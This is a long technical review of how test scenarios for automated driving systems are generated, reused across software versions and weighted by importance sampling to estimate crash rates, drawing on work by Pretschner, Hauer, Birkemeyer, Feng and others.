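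A recorded drive captures the traffic around one car, and any difficulty that traffic posed came from how that car drove. Engineers who replay the recording with another system have no hypothesis linking it to that system's faults, so before running it they cannot tell whether it is a better test than a randomly chosen scenario. As Pretschner and colleagues put it, a good test for a VW Beetle is not automatically a good test for a Ferrari. They apply this to any stored scenario, whether it came from a recording, an expert or an earlier search.

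Older work on software testing supports this reasoning. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared random testing with partition testing, which divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tests each class. To their surprise, partition testing was hardly better. It had a clear advantage mainly when testers drew the classes narrowly around failures they expected and those failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor also argued that once developers have fixed a fault, there is no reason to think the tests that exposed it have any further significance.

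Performing no better than random selection is a serious weakness when faults are rare. If one concrete scenario in a thousand exposes a fault, a tester choosing scenarios at random needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a fault.

But Pretschner and colleagues have shown only that engineers who re-use tests lack a guarantee, not that re-used tests perform no better than random ones. Showing that would require running random scenarios on the same systems and comparing the results, which the 2020 experiment did not do. It is possible that most lane changes in that logical scenario expose C, or that hardly any do. Re-used scenarios should beat random ones whenever two systems share weaknesses. In the earlier cut-in example, Q collides in 14% of random cut-ins that R could survive, but in 75% of those that have already made P collide. Two releases of the same software usually have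 a lot in common, though two very different cars may not.

Researchers have not settled the question by measurement either. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that there was still no basis for an informed technical assessment of what existing test methods contribute.

The argument also applies only to the search for faults. To estimate how often a system fails, engineers need random tests drawn in proportion to exposure, and Hamlet and Taylor make the same distinction. An unfiltered sample of recorded drives comes closer to ordinary use than search results do, but the recorded drivers were reacting to the car that made the recording, not to the new system. A collection filtered for critical moments loses this advantage unless engineers know the exposure of each moment. Hauer and colleagues add that every new version would require developers to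 drive the distances calculated by Kalra and Paddock again, which is infeasible.

### Does a test without a lane change still check something?

Pretschner and colleagues discuss an objection to the opening example. When the updated system stays in its lane, the old scenario still works as a test, but it now checks the requirement that the system should not change lanes in this situation.

They find this plausible at first, but reply that nothing distinguishes this scenario from all the others in which the system stays in its lane. The engineers chose it neither because they expected a fault there nor because the risk is especially high. They didn't base the choice on a requirement either, since none describes exactly this situation. They add that, in practice, there is no explicit specification for a lane-change assistant.

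The reply is valid against anyone who counts the old scenario as a test of the safety distance. A run without a lane change does not help find the closest lane change that the new system will make, and a suite full of such runs would seem more thorough than it is.

It is less convincing as a reason to discard the scenario. The engineers do have a hypothesis about faults here, namely that the old fault might remain or might return with a later change. An earlier version drove too close in this situation, which cannot be said of an arbitrary scenario in which the vehicle stays in its lane. The test may not push the new version to its limits, but it confirms the repair with a single run. Kaner (2003), in *What Is a Good Test Case?*, argues more broadly that test cases can be good in different ways and that none is good in all of them. The definition of Hauer and colleagues covers one of these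 ways.

The remark about missing specifications is also dated. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the rules for automated lane keeping, now covers lane changes as well. It defines when the manoeuvre starts and ends, and the area around the vehicle in which other cars could matter. That area extends ahead to a minimum following distance and behind to a "critical distance". In March 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO 23792-2, which contains requirements and test procedures for the lane changes that a motorway system makes at its own discretion. Once a rule states how large a gap has to be, a scenario with a slightly smaller gap is a good test of the decision to stay in lane, by the paper's own standard of testing at the limits. A scenario with another car right alongside is a much weaker test. So there can now be a reason to prefer one scenario without a lane change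 to another. Engineers can judge whether the old scenario qualifies by calculating how close its gap is to the required size.

### Keep the logical scenario and search again

Hauer and colleagues recommend keeping the logical scenarios and generating new concrete ones for each system, as they did in the experiment. For example, "lane change behind another car, both at 80 to 130 km/h" is still worth testing when the software changes. Only the speeds and positions that bring the system to its limits have to be found again. Recorded drives remain useful as a source of logical scenarios and realistic ranges. Earlier concrete scenarios can also serve as the starting group for a new search, an option their 2019 paper mentions.

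Testing each system in its own worst-case scenario also lets engineers compare versions more fairly. In B's scenario, A and B look almost equally safe, with 2.6 and 2.8 metres to spare, but their margins differ by almost 17 metres when each is tested in its own worst case.

Waymo organises its tests in a partly similar way. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes test requests that define logical scenarios with ranges of speeds and accelerations, from which engineers create several concrete scenarios. Some of these apply only to certain vehicle platforms, because the platforms have different operational design domains, and a tracking system records which ones belong in each programme's final set. Waymo therefore fits concrete scenarios to the conditions in which a platform drives, while Hauer and colleagues go further and fit them to each version's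 behaviour.

Searching again for each version takes more computing time, because a search in the experiment took 400 runs and replaying a stored scenario takes one. In their 2019 paper, Hauer and colleagues worked with 24 types of motorway collisions and near-collisions, drawn from a large study of everyday driving. Searching all 24 at 400 runs each would take 9,600 runs for every version. At 22 seconds per run, as in the experiment, a simulator working in real time would need almost 60 hours, compared with 9 minutes to replay one stored scenario of each type. Many computers can share the work, but the most complex of the 24 types has ten open values instead of five and would probably need a longer search. Hauer and colleagues accept the extra computing as unavoidable unless engineers can argue that the old tests are still good.

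A new search doesn't guarantee a good result either. Pretschner and colleagues concede that one can't be sure a heuristic search has found the worst case, and that the search requires simulation models of the system and its surroundings. They also know of no obvious way to tell when a list of scenario types is complete, or when a type includes all the quantities that matter. They suggest using recorded drives to check both, for example to see whether a wet road makes a difference.

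The right quantities to vary in a logical scenario also depend on the system. A crossing-pedestrian scenario that leaves out clothing would never have revealed the failures with reflective strips in the American braking tests, however long the search. Engineers who re-use a logical scenario therefore have to check that its open values include the conditions that could trigger the new system's weaknesses. The lane-change experiment didn't raise this problem, because all three versions had the same design and no sensors.

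Hauer and colleagues allow engineers to re-use concrete scenarios only if they can give independent grounds for believing that the tests are still good, such as knowing that the driving behaviour has not changed. Conventional tests, such as those for door locks, can usually stay as they are. Under the slightly different criterion in the 2021 article, new tests are needed when a change is connected with the function that the test addresses.

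System C shows the risk of relying on that judgement. Softening the speed controller for comfort undid the repair that had turned A into B, yet an engineer could easily have thought that the change had nothing to do with the safety distance. A single run of either old scenario on C would have exposed the mistake.

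## Which ways of generating scenarios need information about the system?

Hauer and colleagues ran each version of their lane-change system 400 times to find its worst case. The resulting scenarios are tailored, because they depend on information about the system under test. Other methods produce generic scenarios without running the system or using information about how it works. Generic scenarios need little extra work for a new vehicle or version, but they can miss its weaknesses. The methods also differ in the kind of information they need, which matters for reusing a suite.

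### Four kinds of information

Engineers nearly always know a system's function and its operational design domain, such as cruise control for motorways. This is enough for them to leave out tram crossings and include slower cars ahead. If they also have physical data, such as the range of the sensors and the strength of the brakes, they can calculate which scenarios will be difficult for the system. They could use the radar's opening angle in the earlier example to work out that the car would detect a truck on a bend too late.

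Observed behaviour is a record of what the system did in test runs, such as when it braked and how close it came to other cars. It can include effects that nobody would predict from a data sheet, but engineers need the vehicle or a simulation model of it to obtain this record. Internals are the rules, equations or neural networks inside the software. Engineers can use them to calculate how the system's reaction would change if another car moved slightly differently, but usually only the developer has them.

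### What each method has to know

Engineers extract scenarios from recorded traffic by searching for certain features, such as a car moving into the lane close ahead. The only information they need about the system is its operational design domain, so that they record on the right roads. Unfiltered recordings also show the exposure of each scenario. Engineers who use the other methods have to get exposure from another source if they want to estimate a failure rate.

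Experts can write scenarios from the function alone. They can also add physical data, as they did for the SPIDER robot's emergency brake.

Combinatorial generation splits scenarios into elements, such as road type and weather, and combines them systematically. In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) list the conditions to consider and the combinations that are impossible. Their tool then selects combinations, picks a suitable stretch of map for each and fills in the remaining values within their ranges. It selects the combinations without using information about how the system drives. The scenarios still exposed serious problems in the open-source driving system Apollo 6, which could not make some simple right turns. Scenarios that are not tailored to a system can reveal faults this basic.

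Search-based generation normally needs observations of the system's behaviour. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes naive search, which samples or combines values without using earlier results, from guided search, which uses the results of each round to direct the next. How much information about the system a guided search needs depends on how it scores scenarios. If the score is the closest distance during a run, engineers have to run the system. Ponn and colleagues needed only a model of the sensors to search for hard-to-detect paths.

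Other searches shrink the drivable area, the space a vehicle could physically reach without a collision. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that this makes a scenario critical independently of any particular planner. Calculating the drivable area requires knowing the vehicle's physical limits but not its driving software.

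Gradient methods calculate how quickly the score changes with each quantity in the scenario, then adjust all the quantities together to make the score worse. In the earlier cut-in example, the margin is d − v·t − v²/(2a), so its rate of change with the speed difference v is −(t + v/a). At 15 m/s, raising the speed difference by 1 m/s reduces the margin by about 4.1 metres for system P and 2.9 metres for system Q. This calculation requires the system's reaction time t and braking a. For a neural network planner, it requires the network's weights or a copy trained to imitate the network, as in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). Engineers without the weights or a copy can estimate the gradient by changing one quantity at a time and running the system again. With ten quantities, each step then takes eleven runs.

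But the gradient doesn't have to pass through the driving system. Zeng and colleagues start from a traffic scene in which the vehicle under test drives on. They use equations of motion and a formal description of the scenario to calculate the smallest change to another car's movement that produces, for example, a cut-in at an unsafe gap. They then calculate a response that would avoid the danger. The starting scene can come from a traffic model, so the method doesn't need a driving system. Learned planners still failed more often on these scenarios than on the original scenes.

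In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a generative model steers one adversarial car and updates its movement during the run, based on how the vehicle under test reacts. It treats that vehicle's planner as a black box. The adversary can start out the same for every planner, but each planner ends up in a different scenario.

Each method therefore covers a range of the scale:

| Method | Version that needs least | Version that needs most |
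|---|---|---|
| Extraction from recorded traffic | Recordings from suitable roads: operational design domain | Disengagements of the system itself: observed behaviour |
| Expert design | Scenarios written for a function: function and operational design domain | Scenarios based on sensor and braking limits: physical data |
| Combinatorial generation | Combinations of listed elements: function and operational design domain | Combinations checked against the sensor's view: physical data |
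| Search-based generation | Search for a small drivable area: physical data | Search for the closest distance in test runs: observed behaviour |
| Gradient methods | Attack on a car that does not react: function and operational design domain | Gradient through the planner or a copy of it: internals |

### What 892 articles showed

The 2023 review by Birkemeyer and colleagues examined how much of the field uses system information. They searched the ACM and IEEE libraries and Google Scholar for peer-reviewed work published before 2023, found 892 articles, and kept 159 after removing duplicates and work on other subjects. Two researchers checked each classification. However, the review's chart of individual articles runs only to number 151, and *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, a later summary by Birkemeyer and Schaefer, gives the number as 150.

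The review assigned each article to one of five groups of techniques: data-driven, optimisation-based, combinatorial, expert-based and random. About a tenth of the articles combined several techniques, and the review placed these in the group that most influenced the choice of values. Data-driven methods were the most common, and random generation was so rare that the review left it out of the later comparisons.

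The optimisation-based methods mostly needed information about the system under test, while most of the data-driven, combinatorial and expert-based ones did not. This agrees with the scale above, but the review records only whether a method needs such information. It therefore groups a search for a small drivable area with a search that runs the driving system 400 times, although the first can be used for every planner in a vehicle and the second must be repeated for each version of the system.

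The review describes the field before generative models became common. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies and ten earlier surveys, selected from the literature up to October 2025. It separates traditional methods from those assisted by AI, such as language models and diffusion models, which create traffic by gradually removing noise from random data. It sorts the newer methods by generation strategy, learning method, type of data and controllability, but not by whether they need the system under test. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also groups earlier methods by technique, as knowledge-based, data-driven or search-based.

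Among the newest methods, technique has become a poor guide to the information needed. Zeng and colleagues compare eight approaches, including their own, that generate attacks on a vehicle. Four need someone to supply the planner they attack. The other four attack a stand-in, such as a vehicle driven by the generator itself or by a language model, so a developer could run them without the system under test. Under the review's scheme, all eight would probably still fall in or near the optimisation group.

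### Covering the domain and finding the hazards

Birkemeyer and colleagues draw two requirements for a scenario suite from ISO 21448. The suite must model the whole operational design domain, situations outside it, and foreseeable misuse. The scenarios must also help shrink the set of hazardous scenarios, especially the unknown ones.

Generic methods suit the coverage requirement because the roads, weather and traffic in a domain are the same whichever system drives there. Engineers can therefore work through these conditions in order. They call this exploration, which means spending test runs on parts of the scenario space not yet tested. A search guided by one system's low scores leaves most of the domain untested.

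Tailored methods suit the hazard requirement because a scenario is hazardous only in relation to a system. When a search finds a near miss, it tries similar scenarios until one results in a crash. Testing near the worst results so far is called exploitation. It produces many failures per run, but it can stop at the worst scenario in one neighbourhood and miss a worse one elsewhere.

Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that no existing technique meets both requirements. Each automated method they reviewed omits something likely to matter in a real domain, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, snow, motorbikes or a defective traffic-light bulb. Experts can add such elements but cannot write enough scenarios. Combinatorial methods do not search for hazards, and data-driven methods depend on what the recordings contain. They therefore recommend combining techniques.

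The recommendation is sound, but the review's verdict is better supported on coverage than on hazards. The review says that no method could model the entire real world, but accepts that a limited domain can be covered. For hazards, ISO 21448 offers no measurable definition, so the researchers used their own expertise and called a scenario hazardous if it deliberately included something like a near miss. They assumed a fully automated vehicle without testing any particular one. This measures whether a scenario looks dangerous, although the review itself says that danger depends on the system.

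Meeting both requirements would not show engineers how often a system fails, because a suite that includes every combination of weather and traffic gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

### A cruise controller with 152 trillion scenarios

Birkemeyer and Schaefer followed the review's advice by combining coverage with sampling. They tested an adaptive cruise control in motorway scenarios.

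They first describe all the scenarios in a feature model, a tree of the elements that the simulator can represent. One branch might hold the type of vehicle ahead and another the rain. The tree also records which elements are required and which exclude each other. Experts divide the range of each continuous quantity, such as speed, into three classes. The model has 197 features and allows about 152 trillion concrete scenarios.

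An algorithm then selects a small suite that contains every possible pair of features at least once. The suite can be small because each scenario covers several pairs. In the first cut-in example, the two speeds, the gap and the lane-change time make 81 combinations if each has three values. These four quantities form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. One scenario covers six of them, so nine scenarios could cover all 54, and such a set exists. For the cruise control, 80 scenarios cover all the pairs, and seven are enough to include each feature at least once.

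Covering every pair of values doesn't guarantee that a failure needing three conditions will appear. In the set of nine, any particular combination of three values has a one-in-three chance of appearing. The set could therefore miss the earlier radar failure if that failure needed a bend, a slow truck and a high speed at the same time.

Fixed values cause another problem, which Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) describe in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*. A speed that represents its class well on a straight road may not do so on a sharp bend. The researchers therefore have the algorithm combine only the discrete quantities and leave the continuous ones open. The resulting semi-concrete scenario might specify a VW Beetle ahead in the rain but give only a range for the speeds. A program then draws values from the ranges at random.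 Engineers can have it draw from a quantity's whole range, or they can split the ranges into smaller ones, cover pairs of these as well, and draw within each.

Schütt and colleagues cite an experiment that supports leaving values open. Mori and colleagues tested a neural network for perception on a regular grid of values and used the results to predict its behaviour between the grid points. The predictions were often wrong, and making the grid finer than a certain spacing did not improve them.

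The last step adds feedback. In the 2023 experiment, a simulated scenario counts as relevant if at least one object enters the sensor's field of view within the first ten seconds. Otherwise the program draws new values, up to 50 times. This prevents tests in which the cruise control has nothing to react to, but the program does not measure how close the system comes to a crash or search for more dangerous scenarios. The feedback therefore uses mostly physical data about the sensor, so two cruise controls with the same sensor and different braking software would get nearly the same suite. The researchers call it a first step towards combining coverage with optimisation.

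### Sixty-two faulty versions

Birkemeyer and Schaefer judged the suites by mutation testing, which means deliberately putting errors into a program and counting how many the tests detect. They made 62 faulty versions of the cruise control, each with one error, and counted a version as detected if it caused a safety-critical incident. The mutation score is the share of faulty versions detected. They compared suites of 7 and 80 scenarios and produced ten suites with each method, because most of the methods involve chance.

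Suites that covered pairs of features scored higher than the smaller suites that covered single features. Random suites of the same size as the pair-covering ones reached a similar median score but varied more, so covering pairs mainly made the scores more consistent. This recalls Hamlet and Taylor's finding that dividing inputs into classes is hardly better than testing at random. Sampling the continuous values improved the suites of seven scenarios but made little difference to those of 80. Feedback brought a further improvement.

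In the 2023 experiment, which used 50 faulty versions and an earlier model with 193 features, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues compared suites with and without feedback in four settings. Feedback improved the results for small suites with values drawn from the whole range (p = 0.03). In the other three settings, the p-values were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so the differences could easily be chance. The result at 0.03 is also weak evidence, because it is only one of four comparisons. Feedback added little simulation, a median of 1.2% when values came from the whole range and 14% when they came from the smaller ranges.

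The evidence for leaving values open is stronger. When the researchers covered pairs of smaller ranges, 80 scenarios with sampled values found significantly more faults than 80 with expert values (p < 0.005). When they drew values from the whole range, 30 scenarios were enough to match the 80 with expert values.

The experiments also test reuse in a limited way, because each suite ran unchanged on dozens of versions of one system. A high score means that a suite can expose many different errors without engineers tailoring it to any of them. But all the versions shared one design, sensor and function. The errors were artificial changes to the controller, and they resemble the software faults of ISO 26262 more than the weaknesses of ISO 21448. For example, a detector can lose cars in spray without any error in the controller. Patel and colleagues also note that the method depends on expert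 knowledge, and an element that the experts leave out of the feature model cannot appear in any suite.

### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Adding real feedback means letting the search follow the system's behaviour, which brings back the weakness of exploitation. Suppose that, in the cut-in example, a search looks for the smallest margin, with speed differences up to 20 m/s and gaps from 0 to 60 metres. The worst case for all three systems is a gap of zero at 20 m/s, where P is 56 metres short, Q 45 and R 31. Although the search has run each system separately, it returns a scenario that none of them could handle. Q's particular weakness, its slow reaction, shows at small speed differences. At 5 m/s and a gap of 5.5 metres, that slow reaction leaves Q only about a metre short, so the search would discard the scenario in favour of worse ones.

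Engineers therefore need to exclude scenarios that no system could pass. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. It calculates that distance from both speeds, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s². An adversary first learns by trial and error to cause such collisions in a simple motorway simulator, and a genetic algorithm then varies the starting positions and speeds. In tests on two driving controllers, the combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone.

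Many of these failures were similar. Humeniuk and colleagues described each one as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. The roughly 200 distinct failures for each controller fell into about 12 patterns. Random starting positions produced fewer failures than the genetic algorithm, but the difference in the number of patterns was not statistically significant. Counting failures without considering their causes can therefore make a guided search look much more productive than it is.

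Diversity methods reward a search for finding something new. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes novelty search, which ignores the usual score and looks for behaviour far from everything in an archive of earlier results. DeepJanus, a tool for testing neural networks, combines novelty with a search for the boundary between passing and failing. Finding this boundary can reveal more about a system than finding its worst crash, because near the boundary a small difference in reaction decides the outcome.

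Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, search for scenarios that have both a high predicted chance of failure and a large distance from the scenarios already selected. The prediction comes from a surrogate model, a stand-in that needs little compute, which they train on the system's training log. The search keeps a scenario if no other is at least as good on both goals and better on one. When progress stalls, it saves one of these scenarios and starts again elsewhere. Compared with a search for failures alone, this found up to 83% more distinct failures in a simulated self-driving car and up to 40% more in a parking task.

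These gains call for some caution because the search starts from situations in which the system had already failed during training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamTest* that such a search can use up its runs finding old failures again. They had several search algorithms propose 50 tests each and counted only failures that were not in the training log. On a simulated car that steers by camera, a genetic algorithm starting from old failures found 3.8 new ones on average, while ranking 3,000 fresh candidates with the same surrogate and running the top 50 found 12.2. In the parking task, the genetic algorithm did better, finding 10.1 new failures against 6.6 for ranking. How much a search should rely on old failures thus seems to depend on the system and the task.

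Recorded failures also go out of date, because observed behaviour is useful information only while the system still behaves that way. When Xu and colleagues ran the fully trained parking system on situations from its log, it passed 71 that were recorded as failures, more than half of the failures in the log.

Another way to enforce variety is to divide the scenario space into cells and keep the worst scenario in each. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* uses a five-by-five grid, with the time gap at contact on one axis and the approach angle on the other. The search makes up to 60 attempts per traffic scene, and a severe crash in one cell cannot replace a milder one in another. In the cut-in example, a grid over speed differences would keep a slow cut-in alongside the fast ones. If engineers also excluded the cut-ins that R cannot survive, the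 remaining cut-ins would reveal Q's slow reaction.

A method can find failures quickly and still find varied ones. *SimFusion* (2026) combines low- and high-fidelity simulators to test two driving systems, including the open-source Autoware. It took 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for a search that used a surrogate model, and its failures were also the most varied on average. In one emergency-braking scenario, however, the surrogate search spread its failures more evenly.

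All these measures compare scenarios or trajectories, so they can miss differences between faults. A detector that loses cars in spray and a planner that brakes too late could cause the same rear-end crash, and a grid over time gap and approach angle would store both cases in one cell. To separate them, engineers have to add spray as a dimension of the grid, which they will do only if they suspect that the system's sensors have trouble with it.

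## How can a shared scenario library be adapted to one vehicle?

The searches described so far find failures but don't measure how often each would happen in traffic. A search can find the same crash fifty times even if the situation arises only once in ten million miles. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need each scenario's exposure (how often it occurs in traffic) and the probability that the vehicle fails in it.

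### From exposure to a failure rate

Suppose that a vehicle fails in only two situations. One in 1,000 of its encounters with other traffic is a tight cut-in, and it crashes in a tenth of those. One in 10,000 is a stopped car behind a bend, and it crashes in half of those. The failure rate is the sum of exposure times failure probability:

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00015,

or 15 crashes in 100,000 encounters. The stopped car is five times as dangerous as the cut-in but causes only a third of the crashes, because it is so much rarer.

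Engineers would need about 640,000 encounters while driving in ordinary traffic to estimate this rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. This is because they would need to observe about 96 crashes, the same number as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Engineers can avoid the wait with importance sampling, in which they test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. If scenario x has exposure p(x) and they draw it with probability q(x), they weight each failure in it by p(x)/q(x). Suppose they draw the tight cut-in in 95% of the tests and the stopped car in 5%. A crash in the cut-in then counts as 0.001/0.95, or about 0.00105, and a crash into the stopped car as 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002. In 1,000 tests they can expect 95 crashes in the cut-ins and 25 with the stopped car. The weighted crashes add up to 0.15, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives 0.00015,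 the true rate.

The correction works for any mix of tests because q(x) cancels out. A scenario that testers draw a hundred times too often gets a weight a hundred times smaller. The only condition is that every scenario in which the vehicle can fail has some chance of being drawn.

The mix affects how much the estimate varies. With f(x) as the failure probability, the variance of a single weighted pass-or-fail result is the sum of p(x)²·f(x)/q(x) over all scenarios, minus the square of the failure rate. For the 95-to-5 mix, this is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The number of tests needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, and with this mix about 780 tests would give the same precision as 640,000 encounters on the road.

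### A library built on a stand-in

Engineers can choose a good mix only if they already have some idea of where the vehicle fails, which is what the tests are meant to find out. One way around this is to run the vehicle many times just to find the mix, but that takes too many runs once a scenario has more than a few open values. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, use a surrogate model instead. They define the criticality of a scenario as

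criticality = challenge × exposure,

where challenge is the probability that the surrogate fails in the scenario. The scenarios with the highest criticality form the library, and testers draw from it in proportion to criticality.

This definition differs from the usual search for the worst case. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that testing it is almost useless for measuring how well a vehicle drives. Their surrogate represents only "generic features", such as keeping a safe distance, which they assume all well-developed vehicles share. They recommend fitting it to recordings of human drivers because little data on automated vehicles was public at the time.

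*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a cut-in, a motorway exit and car-following. The method also covers failures other than crashes. In the exit scenario, the same calculation gives the rate at which a vehicle that waits for very long gaps fails to reach the exit lane in time.

The exposure data for the cut-in came from 414,770 cut-ins that instrumented cars recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Each cut-in was described by the gap and the difference in speed when the other car crossed the lane marking. Dividing these into steps of 2 metres and 0.4 m/s gave 3,420 concrete scenarios. The surrogate was the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow a car ahead, with braking limited to 4 m/s². A scenario enters the library if it contributes more to the surrogate's failure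 rate than the average of the 3,420 scenarios.

### What a wrong surrogate costs

Feng and colleagues prove in Part I that the estimate is correct on average if testers also draw some scenarios from outside the library. Testers can skip this only if the vehicle never fails outside the library, which Feng and colleagues consider unrealistic because vehicles differ so much. They also prove that the estimate's variance comes from the difference between the surrogate and the vehicle, and that it falls to zero if the vehicle's failure probability is the same multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario. The surrogate therefore doesn't need to drive as well as the vehicle. If the vehicle crashes a tenth as often as the surrogate in every scenario, the library is still ideal.

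The zero assumes that a test reveals the failure probability itself, which is true if the vehicle always crashes in a given scenario or never does. In the example, a test shows only a pass or a fail, so some variance remains even with a perfect surrogate:

| Share of tests (tight cut-in : stopped car) | Variance per test | Tests to get within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 67 : 33 (perfect surrogate) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 610 |
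| 95 : 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 780 |
| 99.9 : 0.1 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 21,700 |
| Ordinary traffic | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 640,000 |

The 95-to-5 library comes from a surrogate that hits the stopped car about half as often as it crashes in the cut-in. The real vehicle hits the stopped car five times as often as it crashes in the cut-in, but this large error raises the number of tests by only 28%. The 99.9-to-0.1 library comes from a surrogate that almost never hits the stopped car, and it needs about 28 times as many tests as the 95-to-5 library. With this library, each crash into the stopped car has a weight of 0.1, a hundred times that of a crash in the cut-in, so the estimate jumps whenever the vehicle hits the stopped car.

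If the library leaves out the stopped car and testers sample no scenarios from outside it, their estimate is 0.0001, which is a third too low. The results don't reveal the error, because after about 860 tests the confidence interval is within 20% of the wrong value, and more tests only narrow it around that value.

Testers who stop early can make the same mistake with the 99.9-to-0.1 library. A run of 860 tests has a 65% chance of including no crash into the stopped car, and the estimate and its apparent precision are then the same as if the library had left the stopped car out. The estimate is correct on average over many test campaigns, but a developer usually runs only one.

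Tailoring scenarios to the vehicle mostly reduces the number of tests needed to estimate a failure rate. A generic library still gives the right estimate with more tests, provided every possible failure has a reasonable chance of appearing. The estimate is misleading if the library leaves failures out or includes them so rarely that a realistic number of tests will not reach them.

A library of one system's collisions may miss few of another's. If cut-ins are spread evenly over the ranges in the earlier example, a library containing exactly P's collisions would miss only 4% of Q's, and one containing exactly Q's would miss 10% of P's. Errors of that size are acceptable in an estimate. But the missing cut-ins are the ones that matter to an engineer looking for faults, because they show what is wrong with one system and not the other.

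### Fitting the library to the vehicle

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, call a scenario overweight if it is in the library but harmless for the vehicle, and underweight if it is dangerous for the vehicle but missing from the library. Their adaptive version uses the vehicle's own test results to correct both kinds of error. It relies on Bayesian optimisation, a way of learning about an unknown function from few measurements by choosing each measurement in the light of the earlier ones. Here the unknown function is the difference between the vehicle's failure probability and the surrogate's. The method works as follows:

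1. Testers run 50 scenarios to get a rough picture. They draw about half from the library, where they may find overweight scenarios, and about half at random from the rest, where they may find underweight ones. Like Pretschner and colleagues, Feng and colleagues argue that without information about where to look, no search is better than a random one.
2. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression predicts the difference for untested scenarios from the results of similar ones, and also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. Crashes tend to begin abruptly at some gap, which a smooth prediction would blur. The program therefore first estimates the probability that vehicle and surrogate disagree in a scenario, and then makes separate predictions for agreement and disagreement.
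3. The program adds the predicted difference to the surrogate's failure probability and rebuilds the library. A scenario that the surrogate passes stays out unless the estimated probability of disagreement exceeds a threshold, 0.7 in the case study.
4. The program picks the next test. It favours scenarios where the predicted difference is large or uncertain, and multiplies this by p(x)²/q(x), so that a common scenario which the library rarely draws comes early. It also adds credit for scenarios where agreement itself is in doubt, and now and then picks a seemingly safe scenario at random.

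Testers repeat steps 2 to 4 and then estimate the failure rate with the corrected library. In the two-situation example, the 99.9-to-0.1 library would make p²/q ten times as large for the stopped car as for the cut-in. If the vehicle's behaviour were equally uncertain in both situations, the program would therefore test the stopped car first.

The case study again used the Ann Arbor cut-ins. The vehicle under test was a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Feng and colleagues deliberately chose a different surrogate from the one in 2019, another formula for human car-following, to make the mismatch large. The resulting library held 342 of the 3,420 scenarios, and testers drew a tenth of their tests from outside it. To get within 20% of the crash rate, the simulation needed

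- 190,000 cut-ins drawn as they occur on the road,
- 2,090 drawn from the uncorrected library, or
- 121 with the adaptive method: 50 for the rough picture, 50 for the corrections and 21 for the estimate.

In 100 repetitions, the adaptive method needed an average of 121 tests (standard deviation 18) and always needed fewer than the uncorrected library.

Even with a badly chosen surrogate, the uncorrected library eliminates about 99% of the road tests. Adapting it removes 94% of the remaining tests, a reduction by a factor of about 17. This further reduction matters a lot on a test track, where someone has to stage every cut-in, but little in a simulator. Its size depends on how poor the surrogate was, and the 21 final tests were enough partly because the simulated vehicle gives the same result every time. A vehicle that crashes in only some runs of a scenario would need more tests.

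The method can also miss an isolated weakness. If the vehicle fails only in a cluster of five scenarios far from the library, the roughly 25 random tests in step 1 have about a 4% chance of hitting it. The later random picks raise that chance slightly, but otherwise testers face the same problem as with the 99.9-to-0.1 library. The cut-in has only two values to vary, and Feng and colleagues do not settle how to adapt a library when there are many more.

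In a more recent example, the mismatch has a known cause. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) starts from a formula for the gaps and speeds at which a car can still avoid hitting the one ahead. The formula assumes braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car brakes at only 3 m/s², so it collides in a thin band of situations that the formula classifies as safe. Random tests rarely land in this band, so a surrogate model that learns from test results directs more tests there. The uncertainty then shrinks almost in proportion to the number of tests, rather than to its square root as with plain random sampling, so ten times as many tests reduce it by a factor of nearly ten instead of about three.

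### Five, ten or twenty scenarios

A hundred tests may still be too many for a government agency or test organisation that has to assess many vehicles. With even fewer tests, random draws vary too much and there are too few results to guide adaptation. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore fixes the scenarios in advance and uses the same ones for every vehicle.

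Li and colleagues start with several surrogates, from aggressive to cautious drivers, and assume that the vehicle's failure probabilities are some mixture of theirs. A program then looks for the set of scenarios that minimizes the largest error over all possible mixtures. They prove that this largest error always occurs for a single surrogate, not a mixture, so the program has to check only the individual surrogates.

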